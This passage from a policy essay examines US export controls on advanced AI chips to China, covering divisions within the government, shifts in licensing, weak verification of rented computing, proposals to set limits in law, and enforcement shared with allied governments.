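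The government is also divided. The Bureau of Industry and Security said when it announced the November rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. An agency does not usually say that others wrote its rules. The Washington Examiner, citing Axios, reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, was the only cabinet member to resist Trump's attempts to stop advanced Nvidia chips from reaching Chinese companies through other countries. If so, Lutnick opposed a policy that his department must now enforce.

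But seven of the eleven changes since 2022, including the two most recent, tightened the rules, and presidents of both parties have tightened them. The Information's *Nvidia's Next Headache* reports that White House officials were already discussing further measures with Congress in late October 2026, before Huang resigned. When Nvidia reinstated him, members of both parties said that this made tighter controls more urgent, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang faces Senate hearing as both parties attack his return*. This record is evidence against the claim that America lacks the will to restrict China's chips.

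Keeping the rules consistently strict seems to be the harder part. A government that tightens its rules cannot take back the chips it has already allowed out, and those chips last for years, so a year of permissive licensing weakens the controls long after it ends. Strict licensing can also be reversed very quickly. American policy may look fairly strict when averaged over four years, but a buyer can stock up in a single permissive year.

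Political will is the weakest part of controls on large sales, where officials know who the buyer is and only have to refuse. For rented computing, the lack of a trustworthy way to check what chips are doing is at least as serious a weakness. Even a determined government with ten times the staff would struggle to prove that a customer in Johor is using chips to recommend videos, or to notice a developer renting 300 chips from each of several operators.

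### Depending less on one government

Setting the limits in law would make the controls less dependent on any one president. Under the AI Overwatch Act, a president who wanted to sell Blackwell-class chips to China during the 18 months would need Congress to change the law. But limits set in law are harder to revise when a company designs a chip to fit just under them, and the 2022 limits had to be revised within a year. Congress could partly avoid this problem by setting minimum controls and letting officials add to them. It could also require the bureau to publish its approvals regularly. The 879,000 approvals became public only because a House committee released the records, months after officials had granted the approvals.

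None of this would make the controls less dependent on the United States. That would require other governments that control parts of the supply chain to adopt their own rules, above all the Netherlands for lithography machines, Taiwan for fabrication and South Korea for memory. They could then withhold parts needed for a sale even if an American president had permitted it. These governments would give up substantial income, and they would have little reason to do so while the US government took a 25 per cent share of Nvidia's sales to China. Joint controls are more plausible for chipmaking machines, because few companies are involved and refusing to sell the machines limits China's output for longer.

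Governments could share enforcement more easily than policy. Malaysia and Singapore can inspect datacentres on their own territory far better than one visiting American officer can. They might cooperate willingly if inspected sites got their licences quickly, but under the November rule they mostly face penalties. Several governments could also jointly run the servers for location checks, so that none of them could falsify the results or shut the system down alone. Involving more governments would create more chances for leaks, and more of them would have reasons to ignore violations. But if Washington changed its mind about the controls, the other governments would still be enforcing them.
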